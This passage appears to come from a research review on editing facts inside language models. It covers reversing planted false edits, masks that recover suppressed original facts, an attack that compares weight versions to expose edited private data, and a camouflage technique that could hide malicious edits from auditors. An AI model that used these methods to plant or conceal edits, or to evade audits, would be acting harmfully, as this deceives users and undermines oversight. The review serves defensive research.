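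Deleting the strongest terms affects good and bad edits alike. If a model contains 99 useful updates and one planted falsehood, removing all 100 edits may do more harm than leaving the falsehood in place.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed a more precise method in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026). They keep the strongest terms but weaken some of the numbers in those terms' u and v vectors. Each number gets a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves it largely unchanged and 0 almost removes it.

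The researchers build a rough stand-in for the original model by deleting the strongest terms. They train the gates so that the edited model answers the chosen questions as the stand-in does. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one, where ROME and related methods place the edit. The method needs neither the original model nor a list of the edits to keep.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. They compared their method with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to move the 50 facts back towards the stand-in's answers. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B. "Restored" is the share of the 50 chosen facts for which the next token matched the original model's, and "kept" is the share of the other 50 for which it matched the edited model's.

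| Edits made with | Benchmark | Gates: restored (%) | Gates: kept (%) | Re-editing: restored (%) | Re-editing: kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | CounterFact | 76 | 84 | 76 | 91 |
| ROME | zsRE | 73 | 87 | 61 | 86 |
| MEMIT | CounterFact | 59 | 55 | 59 | 77 |
| MEMIT | zsRE | 47 | 49 | 38 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact | 50 | 57 | 51 | 79 |
| AlphaEdit | zsRE | 41 | 49 | 40 | 46 |

Selective reversal works fairly well for ROME but loses about half of the other edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves those edits better and more stably than re-editing. On zsRE, their method did slightly better than re-editing for this model, and its advantage was larger on GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B. On CounterFact, re-editing preserved more. Reversing one fact at a time usually disturbed the others much less than reversing 50 together.

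The method also assumes that someone has already found the harmful edits. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors could carry over into the reversal, but they did not measure this. A false alarm could lead a defender to try to restore a fact that nobody had edited.

### Facts that remain hidden after an edit

Researchers have reversed edits, and in May 2026 Holmov and colleagues reported evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it.

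A trained mask assigns each weight in an edited matrix either a 1, which keeps the weight, or a 0, which switches it off. The training rewards a mask for making the original answer more probable than the edited one, for switching off few weights, and for keeping the model's outputs close to those of the original model. A single mask had to work for 3,000 edits, so it could not be tailored to just one of them.

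On 1,700 edits not in the training data, the masks made the original answer more probable than the edited one in 68 to 82 per cent of cases for ROME, depending on the model, and in 70 to 78 per cent for MEMIT. The masks switched off between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in the edited matrix. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the experiment does not show how well a mask would handle other kinds of fact.

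Holmov and colleagues then found that the edited layer sends an unusually strong signal to later layers, whose attention modules give it too much weight. The feed-forward modules in those layers work much as they did before the edit. The mask removes the excess attention and restores the original answer.

This would explain why an edited model can repeat a new fact but fail to draw the right conclusions from it. If the old answer is still in the model, an edit meant to remove dangerous or private information may only make that information harder to reach.

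As a side effect, the mask also changed the models' perplexity. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. MEMIT edits raised LLaMA-3.2's perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5. Training the mask requires the original model and its answers. The company that made the model could train the mask and publish it, but a defender who had only the tampered copy could not train one.

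### When the traces of an edit reveal private information

Suppose a company edits a person's phone number out of an open-weight model and releases the new version. The old version still contains the number among its billions of weights. Someone who does not know whose number to ask for may never find it there, but they can compare the two versions to learn where to look.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied secure code) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (February 2026) that someone with access to the weights before and after an edit can tell which subjects from a list of candidates were edited. Across three models and batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, they identified 93 to 100 per cent of the edited subjects on average. They could also narrow down what kind of information the edit had changed, and then get the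 original answer from the unedited model.

The attack works only if the attacker's list includes the right names, but a list of customers or public figures is not hard to assemble. The attacker also needs both versions of the model, which are normally available when a developer publishes an update to an open-weight model. The tests used benchmark facts rather than real private data.

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called "subspace camouflage", which mixes traces of real but unrelated decoy subjects into the weight change. In a test on Llama3-8B with MEMIT, a moderate setting moved the average position of the edited subjects in the attacker's ranking from 51st to 394th, while efficacy stayed at about 95 per cent. With the strongest camouflage, however, AlphaEdit's efficacy dropped from 94 to 46 per cent. The researchers also found that more protection usually weakened the model's general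 abilities, and that the model made more errors about the decoy subjects.

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their attack to check whether an update does only what its publisher claims. But the camouflage would be just as useful to someone hiding a malicious edit from the regulator. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, no one can tell from the weight change alone whether the camouflage has been applied. Protecting the privacy of a repair therefore partly conflicts with making edits easy to audit.

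### Verified updates, declarations and locks

In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose that platforms check claims about how a model was trained, so that people can trust its history. Technical detection would then matter less. Youssef and colleagues also point out that a tampered model may have a name very similar to the original's. Checking the publisher's identity could expose this trick without any analysis of the weights.

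For a full check, the platform could repeat the training and compare the results, but this would be expensive for large models and impossible when the data are private. Small numerical differences between computers can also lead to slightly different weights, so the platform would have to decide how much deviation to allow, and a single edit could be small enough to fit within that margin. A successful check would also not show whether the training data were poisoned.

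Edit declarations would take less work. A publisher would list every edit with its purpose and method, and an auditor could compare the list with whatever tracing found. This would help distinguish repair from sabotage, because an undeclared edit would be suspicious even if its content were true. However, a dishonest publisher would leave malicious edits off the list, so the value of declarations depends on how well auditors can detect undeclared edits. A public list of removed private facts would also disclose those facts, so publishers would need to give such details to a trusted auditor in confidence.

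A third proposal is to build models that only the holder of a secret key can edit. The position paper calls for research on tamper-resistant models in general. If a service keeps its weights on its own servers, ordinary access controls already provide much of this protection. A key is harder to enforce on an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can overwrite them. The scheme would have to make unauthorised edits either fail or ruin the model.

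The mask by Holmov and colleagues is a first step in that direction. When they kept it active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the blocked weights are necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits still worked. An attacker who controls the model file could also remove the mask, make the edit and publish the result, or fine-tune the model instead.

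Of these three safeguards, only the lock has anything like a working prototype in the studies discussed here. None of the studies builds a system for verified updates or edit declarations, or a model with a secret editing key. The detection and reversal methods exist as research code, but their tests mostly use factual edits from benchmarks. It is still unknown whether these methods can find or undo a backdoor such as BadEdit, or whether they would accidentally remove a detoxification edit.
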